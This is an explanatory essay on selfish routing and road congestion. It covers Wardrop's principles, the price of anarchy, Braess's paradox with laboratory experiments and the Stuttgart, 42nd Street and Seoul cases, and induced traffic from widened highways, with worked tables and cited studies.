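In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop stated two principles for how traffic might divide among routes. Under the first, every route in use between the same two places takes equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Transport researchers call this the user equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium among so many drivers that one car hardly affects any travel time. Under the second, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible, which is called the system optimum. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) describes the first pattern as the result of travellers choosing selfishly, and the second as requiring someone to coordinate them. On Pigou's roads, the user equilibrium puts everyone on the narrow road, while the system optimum puts half there.

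Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956) that selfish drivers at the user equilibrium jointly minimise a quantity other than their total travel time, although none of them intends to.

To calculate it, we suppose that the cars join a road one at a time and add up each car's travel time at the moment it joins. On the narrow road, the first car finds the road empty and the thousandth faces a 60-minute trip, so the sum for a share x of the drivers is the integral of 60z from 0 to x, which is 30x². The wide road adds 60 minutes for each of the other drivers, or 60 − 60x. Actual travel time on the narrow road is higher, at 60x × x = 60x², because later cars also delay the earlier ones. The table gives both quantities in minutes per driver.

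| Share on the narrow road | Beckmann's function, 30x² + 60 − 60x | Travel time, 60x² + 60 − 60x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| 1/2 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 3/4 | 31.9 | 48.8 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |

A driver who switches from the wide road to a 48-minute trip on the narrow one lowers the sum behind Beckmann's function by the 12 minutes she saves. The function leaves out the 48 minutes she adds in total to the other drivers' trips. Every selfish switch therefore lowers it, and drivers stop switching only when it can go no lower.

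This gives "local optimisation" a more exact meaning than it usually has. Together, the drivers behave like a walker who always goes downhill, but unlike the walker in fog, they do not get stuck halfway. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) explains that Beckmann's problem is convex, so its landscape has only one valley. An equilibrium therefore always exists, and any two equilibria on the same network give the same travel times. The drivers find the lowest point without a map, but the landscape leaves out the delays they cause each other.

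Drivers would settle at the split that minimises total travel time if each road's travel time included the delay they impose on others. On the narrow road this delay is 60x minutes, so the combined time is 120x, which equals the wide road's 60 when x is 1/2. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) state the general result in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. A toll equal to the delay would have the same effect, as Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026) note in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*.

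### How large the loss can be

In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring the inefficiency of selfish behaviour by dividing the total cost at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choices do not raise the total. On Pigou's roads the ratio is 60/45, or 4/3.

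Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst case for every network, of any size and with any number of destinations, on which travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Later, short proofs begin by fixing every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) describes this technique as common in the field. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so no rearrangement can lower the total while the times stay fixed. A better arrangement can save time only because some roads carry less traffic and speed up.

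To bound that saving, suppose a road takes ax + b minutes with x cars on it at equilibrium, and the better arrangement leaves y cars there. Each remaining driver saves a(x − y) minutes, so together they save ay(x − y). This is at most ax²/4, when y is half of x. At equilibrium the road's drivers spend ax² + bx minutes on it in total, so the saving is at most a quarter of their time. The same limit holds for the sum over all the roads, so the best arrangement takes at least three-quarters of the equilibrium total, and the ratio is at most 4/3. Pigou's example reaches this limit because everyone starts on the narrow road, its travel time has no fixed part (b = 0), and half the drivers leave.

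Real roads hardly slow until they are nearly full, and then slow sharply. To model this, suppose the narrow road takes 60xᵖ minutes. At equilibrium everyone still uses it and spends 60 minutes, but the average time under the best arrangement falls far below that as p rises.

| Power p | Best share on the narrow road | Time on the narrow road | Average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
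| 1 | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 20 min | 36.9 min | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 12 min | 27.9 min | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.5 min | 17.1 min | 3.51 |

With a power of 4, sending a third of the drivers the long way round cuts the short trip from an hour to 12 minutes. Each ratio in the last column is also the worst possible for any network whose curves go no higher than the corresponding power. O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016), in *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand*, give the formula for this bound as 1/(1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)), where p is the power. The bound keeps growing with p. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, note that there is no bound for curves on which the travel time goes to infinity as a road fills up.

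### The same roads with more or fewer drivers

These worst cases require a particular amount of traffic as well as particular roads. We can return to the version where each car adds 3.6 seconds and vary the number of drivers.

| Drivers | Average time at equilibrium | Lowest possible average | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 min | 30 min | 1 |
| 750 | 45 min | 40 min | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 60 min | 45 min | 1.33 |
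| 2,000 | 60 min | 52.5 min | 1.14 |
| 5,000 | 60 min | 57 min | 1.05 |

A planner would start sending cars along the wide road once there were more than 500 drivers, but selfish drivers do not use it until there are more than 1,000. The ratio climbs between those two levels. Above 1,000, the extra drivers take the wide road in both cases, and the ratio falls. O'Hare and colleagues give a similar explanation for the rises and falls in larger networks, where routes come into use and drop out of use at different levels of traffic under selfish and planned routing. Cominetti and colleagues proved that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and everyone makes the same trip, the ratio always peaks at a level of traffic where the set of routes that selfish drivers use changes. In one of their networks, with five routes, the ratio rises to 1.14, drops back to exactly 1, climbs to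 1.26 and eventually returns to 1 and stays there.

Selfish routing tends to be efficient in very light and very heavy traffic. When the roads are nearly empty, drivers barely delay each other, so the quickest route for one is also the best for all. When the roads are very full, delay makes up almost all of every trip. If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, total travel time is then almost exactly twice Beckmann's function, so the selfish division of traffic, which minimises Beckmann's function, also nearly minimises total travel time. But *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs travel-time curves for which the ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time never settles to 1, even on a few parallel roads.

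### Measurements in real cities

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2008) compares selfish and optimal traffic patterns on the main roads of Boston, London and New York, taken from Google Maps. The Boston network had 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. The model assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere and a delay that rises with the tenth power of traffic, and it sent all the cars from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. Selfish routing added up to 24 per cent to the total time in London, for trips between the Borough and Farringdon underground stations, and up to 28 per cent in New York, for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel. The journal printed an erratum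 in 2009, but O'Hare and colleagues still gave 1.3 as Boston's peak in 2016.

These percentages come from a model of drivers, not from observation. Each is the peak for one trip, at the traffic volume where selfish routing does worst. Even so, they are far below the theoretical maximum ratio of 3.5 for a tenth-power curve.

*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) studied real travellers using data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, in which tens of thousands of students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds. The paper divided the recorded duration of the students' morning trips to school by the fastest times Google gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with its times for light traffic.

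Neither figure is a true price of anarchy, because Google reports the quickest trip for one traveller, not the best arrangement for all of them. The light-traffic figure can serve as a ceiling on it, since no plan is likely to get people to school faster than nearly empty roads would. *When is selfish routing bad?* uses the Singapore result this way to conclude that the true ratio is below 4/3. But the figure mixes car passengers with students on buses and trains, whose ratio was about 1 and who had little choice of road. For cars alone, the ratio was 1.40 in heavy traffic and 1.94 in light traffic, and a ceiling of 1.94 doesn't rule out much.

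The data are more useful for testing Wardrop's first principle. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left at about the same time and travelled to the same school by the same means. The average student took about six minutes longer than the fastest in the group, with the average excluding that fastest student and the slowest 5 per cent of trips. Among students who always used the same means of transport, about 94 per cent also kept to the same route. Their habits were stable but not the quickest available, so they were only roughly in a user equilibrium.

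Newer calculations for whole cities give smaller losses. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) computed the gap on five standard test networks and found that it ranged from 1 per cent in Anaheim to 4 per cent in Sioux Falls. One of the five covers eastern Massachusetts, where *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) had developed a way to infer drivers' destinations and how they chose their routes from real traffic data. These networks include trips between many pairs of places, 528 in Sioux Falls, while Youn and colleagues concentrated on a single pair at its worst moment. Rerouting drivers in Anaheim would apparently help little. Traffic there could still be bad, because the gap compares two ways of handling the same trips, and both may be slow.

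All these ratios also count everyone's minutes equally, so a ten-minute delay counts the same for a plumber on the way to a burst pipe as for a tourist. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich under different tolls, using several assumptions about how far one can compare the losses of one group of travellers with the gains of another. The toll that looked worst under one assumption was not the worst under the others.

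### What navigation apps change

A navigation app that shows every driver the quickest route moves traffic closer to the user equilibrium, which can lengthen the average trip. If half of Pigou's drivers did not know about the narrow road, the average trip would take 45 minutes. An app that told them about it would raise the average to 60 minutes.

Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025), in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, studied less extreme ignorance. Drivers in their model are unsure which kind of road is which, so they judge each road by a weighted average of its true travel time and that of the other kind. On Pigou's two roads, putting a weight of 10 per cent on the wrong kind sends 10 per cent of drivers along the wide road and cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 54.6. In large grids that mixed fast and slow roads at random, a weight of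 up to a third shortened the average trip whatever the proportion of each, though by no more than about 5 per cent. Near-total ignorance made traffic much worse, because drivers then took slow roads needlessly.

An app could produce the same benefit on purpose, if drivers accepted routes slightly slower than the best. Cheng and Jiang calculated how much time this tolerance could save. If ten copies of Pigou's pair of roads are placed one after another, selfish drivers take all ten narrow roads and spend 600 minutes. Suppose an app assigns each driver the wide road on one of the ten stretches, spreading these detours evenly. Each narrow road then carries 90 per cent of the drivers and takes 54 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 9 × 54 + 60 = 546 minutes. A driver who ignored the app and took only narrow roads would need 540. Each driver therefore follows a route about 1 per cent slower than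 the quickest one available, and everyone's trip is 9 per cent shorter than under selfish routing.

The drivers on this long route take turns within a single trip, so nobody always goes the long way. With only one pair of roads, a tolerance of 1 per cent shortens the average trip by about 1 per cent. Cheng and Jiang proved that in the most favourable networks where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the saving can reach roughly the square root of the tolerance, or about 10 per cent for a tolerance of 1 per cent. The loss can be just as large if drivers end up on slightly slower routes in an unhelpful pattern. But in cities like those in the test networks, no app can save more than the few per cent by which selfish routing is slower than the optimum.

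Larger sacrifices are harder to obtain. A driver who cares only about her own time will ignore an app that sends her along Pigou's wide road if she knows the narrow one takes 30 minutes. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, cite a proof that recommendations cannot move fully rational drivers away from the user equilibrium in models with very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. They doubt that this describes real traffic, since Google Maps and Waze influence where people drive. They simulated drivers who learn by trial and error which route is fastest, on a network where a new road slows everyone down. Their algorithm, which chooses the signal each driver sees while learning, steered the drivers to the system optimum even when there were many of them. But the method works by shaping what drivers learn,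 and the researchers call the task a manipulation problem. A driver who understood this could reasonably object, even if her own trips got shorter.

Direct coordination avoids that difficulty if the drivers agree to it. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) describes CityNav, which uses large language models to plan the routes of many vehicles together. In a simulation on New York's road network, CityNav spread cars more evenly than a standard algorithm that finds each car its shortest path, and it relieved the worst congestion in the centre. But real drivers avoid roads they know to be jammed, so this comparison doesn't show how much CityNav would improve on ordinary selfish driving.

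The system optimum still requires some drivers to take slower routes. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* proposes a rota for self-driving cars that follow instructions. Each day the cars divide among the routes in the proportions of the system optimum, but an algorithm changes which cars take the slow ones, so that over time everyone making the same trip averages the same travel time. On Pigou's roads, each driver would alternate between 30 and 60 minutes.

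Human drivers would be tempted to cheat on their slow days, since taking the narrow road would save them half an hour. The other drivers could not retaliate, because nobody notices one extra car among a thousand. An app that kept records could detect the cheating and stop giving fast days to drivers who skipped their slow ones. But if a rival app always showed the quickest route, its users would benefit from the narrow road that the first app's users had kept clear, and the first app would lose users unless the slow days delayed them very little. A rota also treats all mornings alike. A driver assigned the wide road on the day of a job interview might gladly pay someone to swap, and an app could arrange that.

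## A new road that makes every driver slower

Pigou's narrow road saves selfish drivers no time. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer, even when the number of drivers stays the same and each takes the quickest route.

In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers cross a region every morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow stretch, which takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it, and continues from a town on a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, with another town between them. Drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, some would switch. With 2,000 cars on each narrow stretch, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. No other split gives a lower average, so selfish drivers do as well on these roads as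 they would under central planning.

The region then builds a link from the northern town to the southern one, so short and wide that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now take the northern narrow stretch, cross over and finish on the southern narrow stretch. The first driver to try it needs only 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 drivers do the same, each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80.

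No driver gains by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes, 40 on the narrow stretch and 45 on the wide one. The link is the best choice whatever the other drivers do, because it replaces a 45-minute wide stretch with a narrow one that takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car in the region on it. The table shows what happens as more drivers use the link, if the rest divide evenly between the old routes.

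| Drivers using the link | Trip with the link | Trip by an old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,500 | 65 min | 77.5 min | 69.7 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | 85 min | 80 min |

The first driver to use the link saves 25 minutes and adds 0.6 seconds to each of 2,000 other trips, or 20 minutes in all, so total travel time falls. The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes but adds a total of 40 minutes to the other drivers' trips. Once more than 2,500 drivers use the link, even their trips take longer than before it opened.

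This is a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players. Using the link is a dominant strategy, and when everyone uses it each trip takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the link opened. Unlike in the two-player version, the cooperators must also divide between two routes, since the trip would take 85 minutes if all 4,000 chose the northern one. Self-interest leads them to do this, as it did before the link existed.

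A person deciding alone cannot lose by getting an extra option, because he can ignore it. But when other drivers use the link, a driver who ignores it takes 85 minutes to make a trip that used to take 65.

In the 2006 lecture slides *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess recalls that he had just moved from physics to mathematics when a talk by a colleague named Knödel made him want to study Knödel's method of predicting traffic. He did not know Wardrop's work, which he considers lucky. His original paper, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), uses slightly different roads. With six units of traffic and no extra road, every driver takes 83 minutes. The first driver to use the extra road would save 13 minutes, but at the new equilibrium a third of the traffic takes each of three routes and everyone needs 92 minutes. Braess's example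 is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because using the extra road is not a dominant strategy (a driver would do better to avoid it if everyone else were on it), but every driver still ends up worse off.

### How much traffic it takes

The link is harmful only when the number of drivers lies within a certain range.

| Drivers | Trip without the link | Trip with the link | Drivers using the link |
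|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 min | 40 min | all |
| 3,000 | 60 min | 60 min | all |
| 4,000 | 65 min | 80 min | all |
| 4,500 | 67.5 min | 90 min | all |
| 6,000 | 75 min | 90 min | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 min | 90 min | none |

With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the narrow stretches are quick enough that taking both saves time. Between 3,000 and 4,500, the game is the prisoner's dilemma described above. Above 4,500, a narrow stretch would take longer than a wide one if everyone used it, so taking the link is no longer the dominant choice. Some drivers return to the old routes until each narrow stretch carries 4,500 cars and takes 45 minutes, and all three routes then take 90 minutes. As traffic grows further, fewer drivers use the link, and at 9,000 nobody does.

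The damage is greatest at 4,500 drivers, where the trip takes a third longer than it would without the link. That is the largest possible loss on any network where delay rises linearly with traffic. Closing a road cannot save more time than routing every driver optimally would, and on such networks the price of anarchy, the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time, is at most 4/3. Braess found the same pattern in his example, where everyone sensibly used the extra road at two units of traffic and nobody used it at twenty.

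A link can therefore be useful at dawn, harmful in the rush hour and irrelevant on the busiest day of the year. It can also go from useful to harmful as traffic grows. If the region had 2,000 commuters when the link opened, each would have saved 15 minutes. If it had 4,000 twenty years later, each would be losing 15 minutes.

Closing the link at rush hour is a simple remedy, but not quite the best one. Average travel time is lowest, at 64.7 minutes, when 500 of the 4,000 drivers use the link. A toll that drivers value at 22.5 minutes would produce that split. Drivers on the link would then spend 45 minutes on the road and pay the toll, while everyone else would spend 67.5 minutes on the road. Unless the region returned the toll money to drivers, all of them would be worse off than if it had closed the link.

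### Drivers in the laboratory

The prediction that all drivers will settle into the slower pattern is easy to doubt, because people who meet every day might learn to avoid the link. An experimenter can test it with a fixed number of drivers and known delays, conditions that no city offers.

The best-known test is *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009). In the first of its two experiments, groups of 18 American students chose routes on a network with the same shape as the one above. A narrow stretch cost each user 10 points for every player on it, and a wide one cost a fixed 210. At equilibrium a trip costs 300 points without the link and 360 with it. Each player received 420 points a round and kept what was left after travel, which meant 120 points without the link and 60 with it. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40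 with it, and three played in the reverse order, which made no difference. By the fortieth round with the link, every player in all six groups was using it. The cost of travel rose by only 20 per cent, and earnings halved partly because the allowance was set at 420 points.

In *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows*, the 2007 working paper for a separate study published in 2009, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton report that adding a link of Braess's kind lowered players' earnings, as the theory predicts. Total traffic on each route was close to equilibrium, with some systematic departures that a simple model of learning from past rewards could reproduce. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, describe this study's support as statistically significant but weaker than that from the 18-player groups.

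Gisches and Rapoport made the network harder to understand. They had 180 students at the University of Arizona, in ten groups of 18, choose among four routes, or six when two free links were open. At equilibrium, each player's trip cost 190 points without the links and 240 with them, leaving earnings of 100 and 50 points a round. Half the groups learned everybody's choices after each round, and the other half learned only how many people had shared their own route. Over 60 rounds with the links open, both kinds of group moved towards the 50-point equilibrium, and players earned about 55 points a round in the last ten. The less informed groups moved more slowly and earned 11 per cent more over the 60 rounds. A few players kept to the old routes to the end. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that they may have been signalling to the others to do the same, but hardly anyone followed.

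*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports a Japanese replication in which the players also said which network they preferred. Eight groups of 18 students played 40 rounds without the link and earned about 95 points a round. The experimenters then showed them the network with the link, and 83 of the 144 said they would prefer it. Over the next 40 rounds average earnings fell to between 47 and 59 points, depending on the condition, and every student earned less than before. Asked again, only 10 of the 144 still preferred the link. The experimenters removed it, and earnings recovered. One student had kept off the link throughout, or nearly so. When the other 17 all use the link, a student who stays off it earns 30 points a round less than by joining them, and the other 17 together earn 170 more.

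The loss can be larger when drivers also benefit from sharing a road. *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* describes an experiment on a network where some roads slow down as more people use them, while on other roads users split a cost, as passengers split a taxi fare. In nine of ten sessions, players on the original network settled on the best equilibrium. After a new link opened, many of them left the cost-sharing roads and the average cost of travel rose by 37 per cent.

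These experiments are good evidence that people who want to save time or money will use the new link and keep using it, even with plenty of practice and even though everyone ends up worse off. Players in the 18-player groups with full information could in principle have kept each other off the link by threatening to use it, as two players can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they did not. However, the experimenters chose networks and group sizes for which the paradox holds, so the results don't show whether real cities have roads like this.

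### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Gisches and Rapoport cite a proof by Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden that very large networks with randomly chosen delays almost certainly contain roads whose removal would shorten the trip. Real road networks are not random, however, and Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence for the paradox mostly anecdotal. Three cases come up often. *The Braess Paradox*, a web page from the UMass Amherst group that translated Braess's paper, presents two of them, Stuttgart and 42nd Street, as real examples.

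The Stuttgart story goes back to Knödel, whose talk had set Braess to work. Knödel noted that major road improvements in the city centre had failed to bring the expected benefits. In the usual version of the story, the benefits came only after the city closed one of the streets to traffic. The failure of the improvements can be explained without Braess's paradox. Suppose 2,000 drivers use Pigou's two roads, with half on each, and both roads take 60 minutes. If the city widens the narrow road by half, 500 drivers switch to it from the wide road and the trip still takes 60 minutes. Braess's lecture describes such a case, an old German town with a short road through the centre and a bypass round it, where improving the central road is useless. Under the paradox, the improvement would do harm. The benefits of the closure may not need the paradox either, because closing a side street removes turning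 cars and gives the main road more green time at the lights. That could speed up traffic even if no driver changed route.

New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990. Officials expected a historic jam and did not get one, and a *New York Times* article that December suggested Braess's paradox as a possible reason. But Earth Day fell on a Sunday, when far fewer people drive to work in Midtown, and drivers had heard about the closure in advance. The paradox requires the same drivers to have quicker trips, and the lack of a jam is just as consistent with people staying home or taking the subway.

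Seoul is the most impressive case because the change was large and permanent. In 2003 the city began to demolish the Cheonggyecheon expressway, an elevated road through the centre, and in 2005 it opened a restored stream in its place. In July 2004 it also reorganised its whole bus network, put bus lanes down the middle of main roads and combined bus and subway fares into one system. Afterwards traffic did not come to a standstill, and by many accounts it moved slightly faster. Fewer cars entered the centre and more people travelled by public transport.

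That fall in trips matters because Braess's paradox implies the opposite. *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand* (Levinson, 2026) reworks Braess's example so that people travel less when trips take longer. In the main case, the extra road raises the trip time from 70 minutes to 80 and cuts traffic by 9 per cent. Levinson also tried 143 assumptions about how strongly people respond to trip time. The extra road lengthened trips and reduced traffic in 97 of them, and traffic rose in the other 46. Closing a road that causes the paradox should therefore make trips quicker and increase traffic. If a city closes a road and traffic falls, the likelier explanation is that some people have stopped driving. The new buses made that easier in Seoul.

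The test is not conclusive for Seoul, since the bus reform may have removed more car trips than a quicker network would have attracted. But it does show the difference between two popular arguments against road building, Braess's paradox and the finding that new roads generate new traffic. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a post by the transport modelling firm Veitch Lister, objects to citing the two together as if they were the same. New roads generate traffic by making driving quicker, at least at first, whereas a Braess road makes driving slower and should put people off.

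The strongest evidence that such roads exist in cities comes from traffic models. Fisk and Pallottino found examples in a model of Winnipeg in 1981, and Youn and colleagues later identified streets in Boston, London and New York whose closure would shorten the average trip in their model. But in Youn's model, all the cars in a city make the same trip, and a street that slows them down may be indispensable to everyone going somewhere else. Confirming a case in the field would require closing a road, changing nothing else, and finding that at least as many people as before were reaching their destinations, and in less time. None of the three famous cases has measurements of that kind.

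### Who is to blame for the 80 minutes?

A post on the website Science 2.0 describes 600 commuters whose trip takes 15 minutes when a link is open and 13 when it is closed for repairs. All 600 are the "misbehaving creatures" that cause the traffic jam, and the reader would be one too, because the first person to use the link on the morning it reopens would get to work in 9 minutes.

The 4,000 drivers are the same people before and after the link opens, and each always looks for the quickest route. Before it opens, their choices produce the best possible result for all of them. Afterwards, each driver delays the others by up to 40 minutes in total to save five. If wanting to get to work quickly is selfish, it was just as selfish before the link opened, when it did no harm, so the drivers' characters cannot explain why the trip got longer.

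The drivers could still reduce the delay themselves. A driver who leaves the link while everyone else is on it loses 5 minutes and saves the others 40 minutes in total, so she should leave if she values a stranger's minute at more than an eighth of her own. If all the drivers valued other people's minutes at a quarter of their own, 800 of them would keep off the link and the average trip would drop from 80 minutes to 73.8. That would remove about 40 per cent of the avoidable delay, whereas the same degree of concern removes almost two-thirds on Pigou's roads. Few drivers could be expected to work this out, because each delays any other car by barely a second and sees only that the link is the quickest way.

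The region can count the traffic, calculate the result and close the link by a single decision, while no driver can restore the 65-minute trip alone. It may not have been at fault for building the link if there were only 2,000 commuters then, but it is responsible if it keeps the link open once it knows the figures. The Japanese students made a similar distinction between using the link and keeping it. Nearly all of them used it while it was there, and nearly all wanted it gone when the experimenters asked. This was not hypocritical, because using the link saves a player points whatever the others do, and removing it saves points for everyone.

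## Widened highways that fill up again

Extra lanes on an ordinary highway cause trouble by attracting new drivers, whereas Braess's link slows down a fixed number of drivers. When the Great West Road out of London opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. In 1938 a survey for the Ministry of Transport reported that traffic on both roads had grown steadily ever since, and remarked on how "new roads create new traffic". Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for Britain's Department for Transport, cites this as the earliest official example he knows of.

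More people were buying cars in those years, so traffic would have grown even without the new road. Induced traffic is only the driving that added road capacity causes. Much of the argument about widened highways is about how to separate it from other growth in traffic.

### Why extra lanes attract drivers

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation in 1962 and returned to it in a book in 1992. Some people who would like to drive at rush hour leave home an hour early, take back streets or ride the train to avoid the jam. If new lanes make the rush-hour trip faster, some of each group switch to the expressway, and they keep switching until the expressway is no better than the alternatives. Downs called this triple convergence, because drivers arrive from other times, other routes and other means of transport. *Highway traffic in Britain* (Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández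 and Sanchis-Guarner, 2024) points out that only those who give up public transport add car trips, since the others were already driving.

Widening a road may benefit people who change their departure time, even if rush-hour traffic is as slow as before. A woman who used to leave at half past six and can now leave at half past seven has an extra hour at home.

Slower changes follow as people take jobs further away, households buy cars, delivery firms move their depots, and developers build houses on land that the road has made easier to reach. A government committee that included Goodwin concluded in 1994 that induced traffic may double between the first year after a road opens and the fifth.

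A formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964 gives an idea of how much new traffic it takes to use up a widening. For a road that takes 20 minutes when empty, the trip time is

T = 20 × (1 + 0.15 × (V/C)⁴) minutes,

where V is the number of vehicles that want to use the road in an hour and C is its capacity. V can be larger than C, in which case the extra vehicles have to queue. Suppose 6,000 vehicles want to use a road with a capacity of 4,000, and the authorities widen it to take 6,000.

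| | Vehicles | Capacity | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the widening | 6,000 | 4,000 | 35 min |
| After, with the same traffic | 6,000 | 6,000 | 23 min |
| After, with 25 per cent more traffic | 7,500 | 6,000 | 27 min |
| After, with 50 per cent more traffic | 9,000 | 6,000 | 35 min |

If traffic grows by a quarter, about a third of the 12 minutes saved is lost, and if it grows by half, all 12 are lost. Economists measure this response with the capacity elasticity, the percentage change in driving that follows a 1 per cent change in road capacity. In the last row, traffic and capacity have both grown by half, so the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, the road stays faster than it was before the widening, and if it is above 1, the road ends up slower. The claim that the elasticity is 1 is now called the "fundamental law of road congestion".

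### How much traffic the lanes bring

Comparing cities with many lanes to cities with few does not reliably show how much driving new lanes cause, because governments choose where to build. They may add lanes where they expect traffic to grow, which makes the effect look larger than it is. They may also build roads to help declining cities, which makes it look smaller.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. To isolate differences in road supply unrelated to recent traffic, they predicted each area's stock of interstates from the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railway lines of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network. Railway companies in 1898 could not have known where people would want to drive in 2003, but their routes often made convenient paths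 for highways. They also compared cities directly and followed each city over time. They concluded that driving on interstates rises in proportion to their lanes, and that the response on other main roads is probably slightly weaker.

The extra driving came from residents who drove more, from commercial vehicles and from people who moved to cities with good roads. Little of it shifted from other roads. But the new lanes explain only a small part of the growth in American traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lanes in the average area grew by about 12 per cent, while driving on them doubled. With an elasticity of 1, the new lanes account for an increase in driving of about 12 per cent, and the rest would have come without them.

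Economists have since made similar estimates elsewhere. *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2021) used the routes of Roman roads to predict where European cities have highways today. The British study used the railways of 1870. *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?* (Amedi, 2026), a Bank of Israel working paper, had no historical routes but could follow the cars of individual households.

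| Where and when | What the researchers compared | Capacity elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983–2003 (Duranton and Turner) | Interstates in 228 metropolitan areas | About 1 |
| Japan (Hsu and Zhang) | National expressways in urban areas | 1.24 |
| Europe, 1985–2005 (Garcia-López and colleagues) | Highways in 545 cities | 1.2 |
| Britain, 2001–2020 (Garcia-López and colleagues) | Highways in 218 commuting areas | 1.84 |
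| Israel, 2015–2019 (Amedi) | Urban neighbourhoods | 0.75 |
| Israel, 2015–2019 (Amedi) | Rural neighbourhoods | 0.12, not clearly different from 0 |

The European figure has a margin of error from about 0.6 to 1.8, so a widened road could keep part of its gain in speed or end up slower than before. The estimate also varies with tolls, from 1.9 in cities without tolled highways to 0.3 in cities where all highways have tolls, because tolls deter many of the drivers whom a faster road would otherwise attract. Most of these tolls existed to pay for construction, not to manage traffic, but governments may still have put them on the busiest roads, so the comparison needs caution.

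Amedi's records cover 3.2 million Israeli adults, about two-thirds of the adult population, and the mileage of their cars at each annual inspection. Residents of urban neighbourhoods drove about 0.75 per cent more for each 1 per cent of extra lane length within 10 kilometres. About three-quarters of this increase came from buying cars. Households that stayed in the same home with the same number of cars drove no more than before. The response was strongest among young families on low to middle incomes, who bought a second car. In the centres of Jerusalem, Tel Aviv, Haifa and Be'er Sheva, driving rose by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra lane length. In the countryside, where roads were seldom congested, extra lanes saved little time and had no clear effect on driving.

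Planners may have built roads where they expected more cars. Amedi could not use old routes to rule this out, so the study controls for changes in population, income, employment, bus and train service and earlier car purchases. Unmeasured factors would have to be almost six times as important as these to account for the whole urban effect. The study also assigns driving to the place where the car's owner lives, so it does not show directly which roads filled up.

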